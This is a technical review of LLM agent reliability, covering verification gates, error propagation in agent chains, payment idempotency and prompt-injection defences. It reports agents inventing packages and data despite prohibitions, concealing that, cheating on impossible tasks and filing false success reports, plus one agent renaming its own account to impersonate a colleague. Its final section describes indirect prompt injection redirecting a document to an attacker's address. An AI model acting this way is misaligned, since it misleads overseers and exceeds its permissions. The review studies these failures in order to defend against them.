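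Newer models also invent things when a task is impossible, even without hints. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) asked agents to install software that required a package they could not legitimately obtain. In one of the two systems tested, SetupX with the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

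Pressure to finish seems to affect whether agents disclose made-up data more than whether they use it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) asked agents for reports based on empty or inadequate data. Agents used made-up data in 36 of 63 runs with a prompt that forbade them to stop or report failure, and in 35 runs without it. They concealed this in 13 runs with the prompt but only 2 without it.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that retry loops could encourage such inventions, because the model can learn from each error message what its next excuse has to satisfy. They did not test this, but models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more often with repeated submissions, which is consistent with the suggestion.

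### Giving a component an honest way to fail

The banking agent was required to help the customer but could not, and it was not allowed to say why. A better contract would let it return a "cannot comply" result, a typed failure that counts as meeting the contract. The harness could then show the customer a fixed message and pass the case to a person. One result in the study weakly suggests that this would work. At level 5, agents in four of five bank departments invented faults, but the compliance officer did not, because its formal role made it natural to answer "I am not authorised to comment".

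Zhong and colleagues let models exit an impossible programming task by submitting a phrase that requested human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Matter got the best results by combining a clear way to stop and report the problem with a direct rule. With both in place, a simple agent that Matter had built did not cheat in any of 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the other system, Repo2Run, the exit also had to be a proper tool call, and the prompt had to put less emphasis on passing tests so that taking the exit did not seem like failure.

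The model can also use the exit to give up on hard tasks that it could complete. Developers should therefore measure how often it gives up on tasks known to be possible. Zhong and colleagues found that offering the exit reduced performance on normal tasks only slightly.

A "cannot comply" result needs its own postcondition, since a model can invent a reason as easily as an invoice total. It should contain a reason from a fixed list and a reference to the evidence, which the consumer can check:

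| Reported reason | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| A tool or service failed | Look up the call in the harness's own log |
| The input is unreadable or contradicts itself | Look at the cited place in the source |
| Two rules conflict | Test whether any permitted action satisfies both |
| The task is too difficult | Have another model or a person try it |

Rodríguez and colleagues propose the comparison with the system's records and the test for conflicting rules, but have not evaluated either. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses the same idea in a benchmark, where a simulator produces known failures and the evaluators compare each agent's report with the evidence.

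Tool failures have a simpler solution because the harness makes the calls and can write the error report itself, with the call's identifier attached. A consumer would then treat any technical fault that appears only in the model's text as unconfirmed. Explicit reports also help when the next consumer is a model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models invented a value in at most 1.2% of cases when the tool's response was marked as an error. When the response was marked "ok" but contained no usable value, the rate reached 46.5% for data withheld for lack of permission.

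Reports of success need the same treatment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the false claims it examined overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent's 225 tests passed and it reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes to a branch that the pull request did not use, so the requested change was not delivered.

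## Where to place checks in a chain of agents

A false statement gets harder to check once other agents have built on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this effect in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports, and compared one check at the end with a check at every handoff. The results favour early checks, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because the final check could not change the report.

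### How a wrong cost became an approved conclusion

The chain consists of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, each a call to a language model. The researcher extracts figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The analyst computes growth rates and ratios, the writer turns them into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text that the previous agent passed on, not the filings.

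Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about real filings. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Their example is Boeing, with a true cost of goods sold of 63.1 billion dollars:

| Stage | What the text contains | What someone would need to check it |
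|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A cost of 71.2 billion | One number from the filing |
| Analyst | A rise of 8.3% over the previous year | The costs for both years, and the calculation |
| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to 71.2 billion because of supply-chain disruptions | The same, plus evidence for the cause |
| Reviewer | Approval of the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned | Everything above |

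A rise of 8.3% to 71.2 billion implies a cost of about 65.7 billion the year before. If that figure was right, Boeing's costs really fell by 4%, and the writer explained a rise that never happened. (The example is probably only an illustration, since 71.2 is 12.8% above 63.1 and the program changed dollar amounts by at least 15%.)

### What a checker can still find at each stage

Two checkers examined the text after each stage. GPT-4o had to flag suspicious claims without any reference material, while an ordinary program compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's original text.

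| Text examined | GPT-4o | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline comes at the first handoff, where a figure that anyone could look up becomes part of a calculation. The last handoff makes little difference because the reviewer hardly changes the text. Both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports.

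Better models find more errors at the start of the chain. On the researcher's text, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Even the best model missed about one in seven wrong dollar amounts but only one in 49 wrong percentages, probably because a margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, while $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. The scores are hard to judge because Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for these models, and a model that flagged every figure would score 100%.

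Part of the decline may also be harmless, because agents leave figures out. In a later test without checks, the wrong number was still present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% in the final report. That test used a different model, so these percentages can't be directly subtracted from those in the table. However, the count seems to cover only the injected number, so if the writer drops the 71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3%, the error survives but isn't counted.

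### A final check that could not change the report

To test placement, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a number matcher after the reviewer, and one had the same matcher at each of the three handoffs.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
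| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because the versions used the same matcher. But the versions also differ in what happened after a failed check. At a handoff, the gate marked the wrong figure and instructed the next agent to use the corrected one. The final check recorded the error but let the report through unchanged, so it could not have reduced the number of surviving errors. The difference of 2.3 points, or eight errors, is therefore most likely due to chance.

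A fair test would let the final check hold the report and send it back for correction. In the detection table, the matcher found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text and 91.9% of those in the researcher's. Judging roughly from these rates, a final check with that power would probably have stopped many errors, though fewer than an early check.

Early checks also reduce the work needed for repairs. If a gate rejects the researcher's text, only the researcher has to work again, whereas a late rejection can mean repeating all four steps. In *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses this advantage by pausing at the step that broke its contract and keeping all earlier results. If the step's output was at fault, another agent repeats the step. If the step never received what it needed, the system divides the work differently. Guo and colleagues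 also warn that a step can meet its declared conditions and still mislead later steps, which is a reason to keep a final check.

### Three gates that catch the same errors

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the 346 errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar subtract these from 100% to get the share that escapes each gate, and multiply the results to predict survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

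They measured 16.2% and attribute the difference to errors that the gates missed because of rounding and changed number formats. The product has a more basic problem. At least one gate flagged 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the prediction. (Survival is lower than 23.1%, presumably because some of the missed figures dropped out of the text anyway.)

The first gate flagged 261 errors and all three together flagged 266, so the second and third gates added only five. The first gate had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 errors that the second gate flagged.

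This is unsurprising, because all three gates ran the same program. Suppose one check misses a quarter of all errors. If each check has an independent 25% chance of missing any given error, three checks together miss about 1.6%. But if the program always misses the same quarter and catches the rest, three checks miss 25%, the same as one.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives the general rule. Let α be the chance that a particular error passes one gate. The share of errors that pass k gates is the average of αᵏ over all errors. This is larger than the average α raised to the power k unless every error is equally hard to catch, because the errors that reach later gates are mostly those that pass easily. In a synthetic example, half the answers are wrong at first and α averages 0.3. Assuming that every error has this average α predicts that 2.6% of the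 answers that pass three gates are wrong, but the correct figure is 8.7%. After five gates, the prediction is 0.24% and the correct figure is 4.7%.

Han recommends gates that differ from each other, for example in their model or source of evidence. A 2026 study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, offers some support. In it, two reviews of different kinds, one of them by a second model, covered 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews of the same kind covered 42.7%. The researchers made this comparison after the fact with one of the better pairings, so the true advantage may be smaller.

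The escape rates also understate how well the later gates work. The third gate flagged 37 errors, or 10.7% of all 346, but only about 85 of the wrong figures were still in the writer's text when it ran, so it could have caught as much as 44% of the errors present. Much of the 89.3% escape rate, which Singh and Pawar treat as evidence that errors become almost unrecoverable in prose, probably reflects errors that were no longer in the text.

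The advice to prioritize the first gate is less well supported than it seems. After that gate's warning, the wrong figure was still in the analyst's text in 70.2% of cases. After the second gate, it was in the writer's text in only 24.6% of cases, compared with 65.9% without gates. The second gate found almost nothing new, but it may have helped by repeating the warning. Nobody ran the first gate alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown. A first gate that withheld the wrong figure instead of annotating it might have made the repetition unnecessary.

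### A removed number needs a replacement or a marked gap

In 87 of the 266 interventions (32.7%), the wrong value disappeared but the next agent did not carry the correct one forward, which left the report without that value. The gates rejected a correct value in only one of the 266 interventions.

Singh and Pawar attribute most of the fall in the consistency score, from 4.44 with a final check to 3.93 with gates, to these holes. The size of the drop is uncertain. Reports with a final check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, although that check changed nothing, so the score must vary by chance. Reports with gates scored only 0.23 points lower than the unchecked reports. The score also ignores accuracy. A report that uses 71.2 billion throughout can get full marks, while one that leaves out the cost loses points.

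The gaps left by rejected outputs are still a defect. A reader who finds no cost in the report cannot tell whether the researcher failed to find it, the writer thought it unimportant, or a gate rejected it. An agent that needs the cost to calculate a growth rate may make up the cost, as models sometimes did when a tool failed without reporting an error.

Quarantine should therefore leave one of two things in the place of the rejected figure:

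- A replacement, such as "cost of goods sold: 63.1 billion dollars, from the annual filing". It should enter the next agent's input as the value to use, not as a comment beside the wrong one. Singh and Pawar suggest much the same but did not test it.
- A marked gap, such as "cost of goods sold: withheld after a failed check; do not estimate it, and omit figures that depend on it".

In both cases, everything calculated from the wrong figure must be removed too. If a gate corrects the cost to 63.1 billion but leaves "rose 8.3%" in the sentence, the correct number may make the false one next to it more convincing.

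Replacing a faulty message with a placeholder can help when later stages can still see the original problem. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They put a wrong intermediate result into the first of four stages and let all later stages see the original problem. Replacing the faulty message with a single uninformative line raised accuracy by 20.8 points with Phi-4 and 12.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B, but did not clearly change it with two Qwen models. The placeholder should be short, because filler text as long as the original message was riskier. With Qwen3-14B, such filler made accuracy 19.2 points lower than leaving the faulty message in place.

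Access to the original problem made a larger difference. When each stage received only the previous message, the faulty chain with Qwen3-14B solved about 21% of the problems. When the second stage also received the original problem, the chain solved about 53% and used about 60 more tokens, on top of roughly 900. Part of this gain was unrelated to the fault, because the chain without a fault also improved, from 57% to 70%.

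### What the first gate had in its favour

The gates in the financial chain compared numbers with reference values. A company writing a new report has no such values, since finding them is the researcher's job. Its gate would have to find each figure in the filing and could pick the wrong year or line. GPT-4o's 72.0% without references is probably a better guide to what such a first gate would catch.

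A checker that cannot see the source can reduce accuracy as well as miss errors. Bu and colleagues added an inspector agent to their chain, and accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector had access to the original problem than when it did not. Without access, the inspector changed no answers on the two Qwen models, and on chains with no fault it reduced accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama. The reviewer in the financial chain cannot see the source either, so it can notice that two sentences contradict each other but cannot discover that Boeing's cost is wrong.

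The first gate also had an advantage because all 346 errors entered just before it. In ordinary use, the analyst might also compare the wrong years, and the writer might invent a cause such as the supply-chain disruptions. Suppose the researcher makes 50% of the errors, the analyst 30% and the writer 20%, and each gate catches three quarters of the errors introduced just before it but none that an earlier gate missed. The first gate then catches 37.5% of all errors, and the later gates are worth adding because the second raises the total to 60% and the third to 75%.

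Where to place a check also depends on how far an error would spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. This is a good reason to check shared material before any agent reads it. On clean inputs, however, giving retrieved evidence to one agent, chosen from earlier measurements, produced higher accuracy and used fewer tokens than giving it to the agents at the start, so the start isn't always the best place to add evidence.

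For the invoice pipeline, these results suggest a gate right after extraction, before the amount is added to a daily total that nobody can check against a PDF. A second gate belongs just before payment, because the matcher can also make mistakes and a payment is hard to reverse. It should use different evidence, such as the purchase order, so that it doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

### Two chains in which later agents could see the question

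*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain of planner, executor and critic on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simple version, the agents passed along the question and the current answer. The accountable version added a structured, validated format for each handoff and a record of each agent's answer. Accuracy was higher with the accountable version in 17 of 24 comparisons and lower in five. The average gain was 17 points on programming questions, 4 on exam questions and less than 2 on logic.

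The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, came on programming questions with Claude in all three roles. Barrak credits the structured handoffs, but the planner answers before any handoff. As planner, Claude already got 96% of these questions right, compared with 53.5% on its own in the baseline test. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the first step, perhaps from a different prompt or answer format.

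Barrak's counts of repairs and damage are more useful for deciding where to place a reviewer. As executor, Claude corrected a wrong answer in 10.0% of cases and spoiled a right one in 0.25%. As critic, it corrected 3.0% and spoiled 1.9%, so the errors it introduced offset much of the benefit. These counts require known correct answers, which a working pipeline lacks.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original prompt and all earlier replies, with no gates between agents. Errors shrank along the chain. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35% and weakened 19%, but they also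 deleted 11% and wrongly "corrected" 4%.

In the main test, GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama 3 70B always went last, so the decline in scores along the chain could reflect the models rather than their positions. GPT-5.3's average score equals the first-position average to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the third-position score. A smaller test with different orders suggests that both model and position matter. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was about 0.33, below its 0.42 in first place but above the 0.27 or less that Llama reached in last place.

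| | Singh and Pawar | Barrak | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What later agents see | The previous agent's text | The question and earlier answers | The prompt and all earlier replies |
| Checks while running | Numbers, at the end or at every handoff | Format of the handoff | None |
| Main result | Surviving errors fall from 60.7% to 16.2% with gates | Accuracy changes by −2.3 to +36.2 points | Score for unsupported claims falls from 0.422 to 0.272 |
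| What correction costs | Correct figures go missing | Later agents spoil some right answers | Factual accuracy falls slightly |

All three studies found that correction loses some good content along with the bad. Their results also fit Bu and colleagues' finding that later agents can repair more when they can see the original task. The studies disagree about which position matters most. Barrak found that the planner's errors best predicted failure, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues found that the choice of the last model made a clear difference.

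Singh and Pawar did not test two simple changes to their chain. One was to give the reviewer the filings. The other was to pass each figure in its own field with its source. The 8.3% would then have stayed linked to the 71.2 billion it was based on, and the 71.2 billion to a page where the figure is 63.1 billion.

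## Why errors persisted in 95 failed multi-agent runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The errors in these runs arose on their own, whereas Singh and Pawar planted the errors in their chain. In most of these runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but the agents kept the false belief and based later work on it. A gate that rejects one output does not solve this problem, because the agent's next output can rely on the same belief.

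### How the study traced each error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of agent teams that failed to answer research questions. Who&When supplied 88 of the 95 runs. In 29 of those runs, the team was Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. In the other 59, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of specialised agents for the question. The remaining seven runs come from a second collection that covers several systems.

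For each run, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. They recorded where the error entered, which later steps reused it, where the wrong result appeared, what contradicted the error and how the agents responded.

A run from another dataset illustrates the method. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply. The error was renaming an account instead of searching the directory, and the symptom was the long wait. Two of the agent's observations in between showed what had gone wrong.

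Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators. The closest check is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. This supports the findings about where errors entered, but does not test Claude's judgements about evidence and responses, on which the main results depend.

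Such a test is feasible, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites one in which a different model annotator matched experts' failure labels with 94% accuracy. It is also needed because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges given the same inputs can disagree about the details of a failure. Human labels are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

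### Evidence that the agents did not use

Errors usually entered early. In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the wrong result typically appeared after another 67% of the run. In a separate benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also found that Magentic-One's errors were concentrated early in the run, and that early errors were the hardest to locate afterwards.

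In 42% of the 95 runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision, and in 26% an agent made something up. For example, some agents passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the error was present from the start, mostly because the manager had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

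In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the wrong result came out. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs are 88% of those with evidence. (The counts leave one run over, presumably one in which no agent saw the evidence.)

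The 72% may be somewhat high because Claude knew that every run had failed and was looking for the reason, which makes contradictions easier to notice. The 88% applies only to failed runs. If an agent notices the evidence, corrects the error and answers the question, its run never enters a collection of failures, so the figure does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

### A new plan with the old belief

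An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 14 others, an agent only voiced doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, but none removed all of it.

Magentic-One's design shows how errors can persist. Its orchestrator keeps two records (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *Magentic-One*). A task ledger holds facts, guesses and the plan. A progress ledger holds the orchestrator's answers to five questions at every step, including whether the team is repeating itself. Each sign of a loop or a lack of progress adds one to a counter. When the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan.

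Suppose such a team has to find the purchase order for invoice 1042. The company placed the order in May, but the task ledger gives the month as March. The invented run below follows the pattern that Wang and colleagues describe.

| Stage | Month in the ledger | What the team does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | March | Searches the March orders for the vendor's name | No match, although a delivery note on the screen says "ordered 12 May" |
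| Three more attempts | March | Tries other spellings of the name | No match, and the counter reaches three |
| Second plan | March | Searches the March orders by amount | No match |
| Third plan | March | Opens the March orders one at a time | Finds another vendor's order for 880 euros and reports it |

The loop detector worked, and each new plan changed the next action, but every action still depended on the wrong month. Magentic-One's agents also clear their contexts after each new plan, while the task ledger carries over. If the orchestrator has not copied the date from the delivery note into the ledger, the reset deletes that date while the wrong month stays in the ledger.

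A gate that compared vendors would catch the wrong final answer, but the team would then go back to searching March. To remove the belief, the orchestrator must find the entry "March", replace it with "May" or "unknown", and delete whatever the team concluded from it, such as a note that the vendor has no order on file. Each entry therefore needs a source and a link to the entries that depend on it. Labels that travel with data, the subject of the next section, can provide these links.

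Wang and colleagues use a simple model, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, to show how much such repairs could matter. In each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repairs, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agents have a 25% chance per step of removing an existing error, about 64% survive.

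No response fully removed the wrong state, but this follows largely from the method. The study recorded only errors whose effects lasted until the final failure, which excluded any that agents had completely removed in time. Agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did, and in most of these the agents had corrected the labelled error and then failed because of another. The finding therefore does not measure how often replanning succeeds.

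### Final answers that no agent gave

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs end the same way. The orchestrator sent its model a request to fill in the progress ledger, the model provider's content filter rejected the request, and the orchestrator crashed. The experiment script then printed a line marked "FINAL ANSWER", although no agent had produced an answer.

A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness issued its own answer. This is the study's most reliable result because it didn't depend on a model's judgement. But it comes from a single experiment, so it doesn't show how common such answers are elsewhere.

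The human labels could not record this fault because the harness is not an agent. Zhang and colleagues asked their experts to name the one agent most responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. In the 25 runs where the harness produced the answer, the experts blamed the orchestrator in four and another agent, mostly the web browser agent, in 21.

Those labels may be correct, since the browsing agent may have made a serious mistake long before the crash or opened the page whose text set off the filter. But a developer couldn't tell from them that the scored answer came from a script, and might spend weeks improving the browsing agent while the filter kept ending nearly half of the runs. A program trained on these labels to assign blame would also learn to overlook the filter.

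When a run ends normally, Magentic-One's orchestrator reviews the whole run and gives a final answer or its best guess. The script's answer arrives in the same form, so a consumer cannot distinguish it from such a guess. As on Flight 501, the consumer received a failure that looked like ordinary data. The harness should have returned a typed failure, such as "no answer: the provider rejected the orchestrator's request".

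### What might have reached the errors

Claude also judged that restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state, which this restore would not have reverted.

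The figure of 56 is open to doubt, because a model can choose differently when it runs again from the same point. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents from the restored state to test it. They also did not test their list of controls, which shows how often Claude judged that each control would have detected the error and reached the affected state.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
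|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused | 70 | 11 |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| A check of beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

Checkpoints score only 1 here, although restoring one would have been enough in 35 runs. This is probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so another control has to trigger the restore.

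The judge's high score mostly repeats the finding that 68 runs contained evidence. It depends on the assumption that a judge would have recognised the evidence, but in 41 runs an agent had it in its input and did not mention it. The study included no successful runs, so it cannot show how often a judge would have interrupted agents that were doing well. Wang and colleagues say that these are judgements about traces, not tested interventions.

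Requiring a source for each stored fact seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, since ordinary code can enforce much of it. The harness can reject an entry without a source and check that the cited page or tool call appears in its own log. That would stop many made-up facts, but it wouldn't catch an agent misreading a real page.

### When a rollback causes a second payment

None of the 95 runs had lasting effects on an outside system, so the study cannot show what happens when an agent has already paid someone. In that case, restoring an earlier state can create a new false belief, because it erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment itself.

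*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invoice payment in LangGraph, a framework that saves an agent's progress after each completed step. One step both submitted the payment and fetched the receipt. The payment went through, but the receipt request failed, so LangGraph never saved the step as complete. It resumed from the previous state, in which the payment was approved and still appeared to be pending, and paid again.

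Changing whether the agent acts or records first does not help. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action that was recorded but had never happened. These rates are high because the researchers interrupted every workflow between the two steps. In ordinary benchmark tasks, only 40 of 1,735 executions left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, mainly because few tasks acted on outside services.

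A program's saved state may not show that a step ran twice. In a test of the CrewAI framework, *Resume Means Resume* (2026) found that a resumed program repeated a completed step and still ended with the correct value in its counter. If that step had charged a card, only the payment provider's records would have shown the second charge.

### Idempotence keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending 800 euros is not. An idempotency key makes a payment idempotent. The client attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the server carries out at most one request with that identifier. If the identifier arrives again, the server returns the original result.

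An agent can instead check whether an action went through before retrying it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured when this works by running 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models and injecting faults into their requests. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

| What happened to the request | What the agent can see | Episodes with a duplicate |
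|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | The completed action, if the agent looks | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | Nothing until it arrives | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | An ordinary confirmation, so the agent has no reason to look | 74% |

In the second case, even a careful agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always resends a lost request within ten minutes will therefore also resend one that arrives after eleven, and the service will carry out both. Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes, but with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%.

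When every service accepted keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. Agents also reported their results unreliably, claiming success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

Letting a model write its own keys is especially risky after a rollback. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent made a bank transfer with a reference number it had generated. After a restore, it generated a new number, so the bank treated the retry as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The harness should therefore create the key and store it where a rollback cannot erase it.

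The key should identify the intended payment, for example by vendor number, invoice number and instalment. If it included the text of the payment message, even a small change in wording would change the key. If it left out the instalment, the bank would refuse the second of two legitimate payments.

Keys also work only if the server recognises them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that repeated a call when its confirmation was lost, and 53% of trials produced duplicates. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services recognised them. In a later test with two commercial models, 33% of otherwise solvable tasks recovered correctly with the original services, compared with 97% when all twelve recognised keys.

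### Unknown outcomes and compensating actions

For the invoice pipeline, a safe payment step could work as follows:

1. Before it contacts the bank, the harness writes down the intended payment and its key.
2. It sends the payment with the key, and records the bank's answer.
3. After a crash, it looks for the record. If the bank's answer is there, the harness returns that answer and sends nothing.
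4. If only the intention is there, the outcome is unknown. The harness sends the same request with the same key, or, if the bank does not support keys, holds the payment and asks a person to check the account.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends nearly the same set of outcomes and suggests testing them by killing the program just after the external action succeeds. *Nexus* (2026) describes a journal that pauses on an unknown result until the caller explicitly accepts the risk of a retry. This pause quarantines the action, and the person who releases it needs the bank's records because the agent's memory cannot show whether the action succeeded.

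A key prevents a second payment but doesn't correct a first payment that was wrong. Correcting it takes a compensating action, which offsets the original one, as a refund does. Database researchers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a visa appointment, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

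Keys do not repair such half-finished work. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-part changes, neither plain retries nor a key for each call recovered any of them. Checking the current state first recovered one. In the other three, the check could not detect the unfinished part or the agent had no permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues did not test sagas.

Compensation may fail or only partly undo an action. The vendor may refuse the refund, the flight may be non-refundable, and a crash during the refund can leave it unclear whether the refund went through, so it needs a key too. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. A sent email can only be followed by a correction, which the recipient may read too late. Actions that are hard to offset are better held in an outbox until every earlier step has passed its checks. In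 the invoice pipeline, the email telling the vendor that the money is on its way should wait until the bank has confirmed the payment.

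## Suspect output that may be stored but may not choose actions

The team that searched the March orders could have repaired its notes if each note had linked to the entry it was based on. Security researchers have built systems that keep such links, mainly to defend against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or document, and the model that reads it follows it. The systems let an agent store suspect text and pass it on, but prevent that text from determining the agent's actions.

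### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and calls tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes that text but has no tools, so it cannot carry out an injected instruction such as "delete all emails". A controller, which is ordinary code, stores the quarantined model's replies as variables and passes only their names to the privileged model. For example, the privileged model can request a summary of an email stored as VAR1, then instruct the controller to display the summary, stored as VAR2, without receiving either text.

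Willison allowed one exception, when the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories. The controller can verify the choice and pass it to the privileged model, because a category name can't contain an instruction. He still called his proposal "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single coding mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

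*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) identifies a further flaw. An attacker who can't choose the tool may still choose its inputs. When the quarantined model looks for Bob's email address in meeting notes, a line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends Bob's document there without ever seeing the address. The paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels that record where each value came from. Willison accepted the criticism and endorsed the new design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

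### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a contract open and asks an assistant to "send the document to the address in yesterday's notes". CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The planner, CaMeL's privileged model, sees the request and the list of tools but not the notes. It writes a three-line program in a restricted form of Python: read yesterday's notes, have the quarantined model find an address in them, and email the contract to that address.
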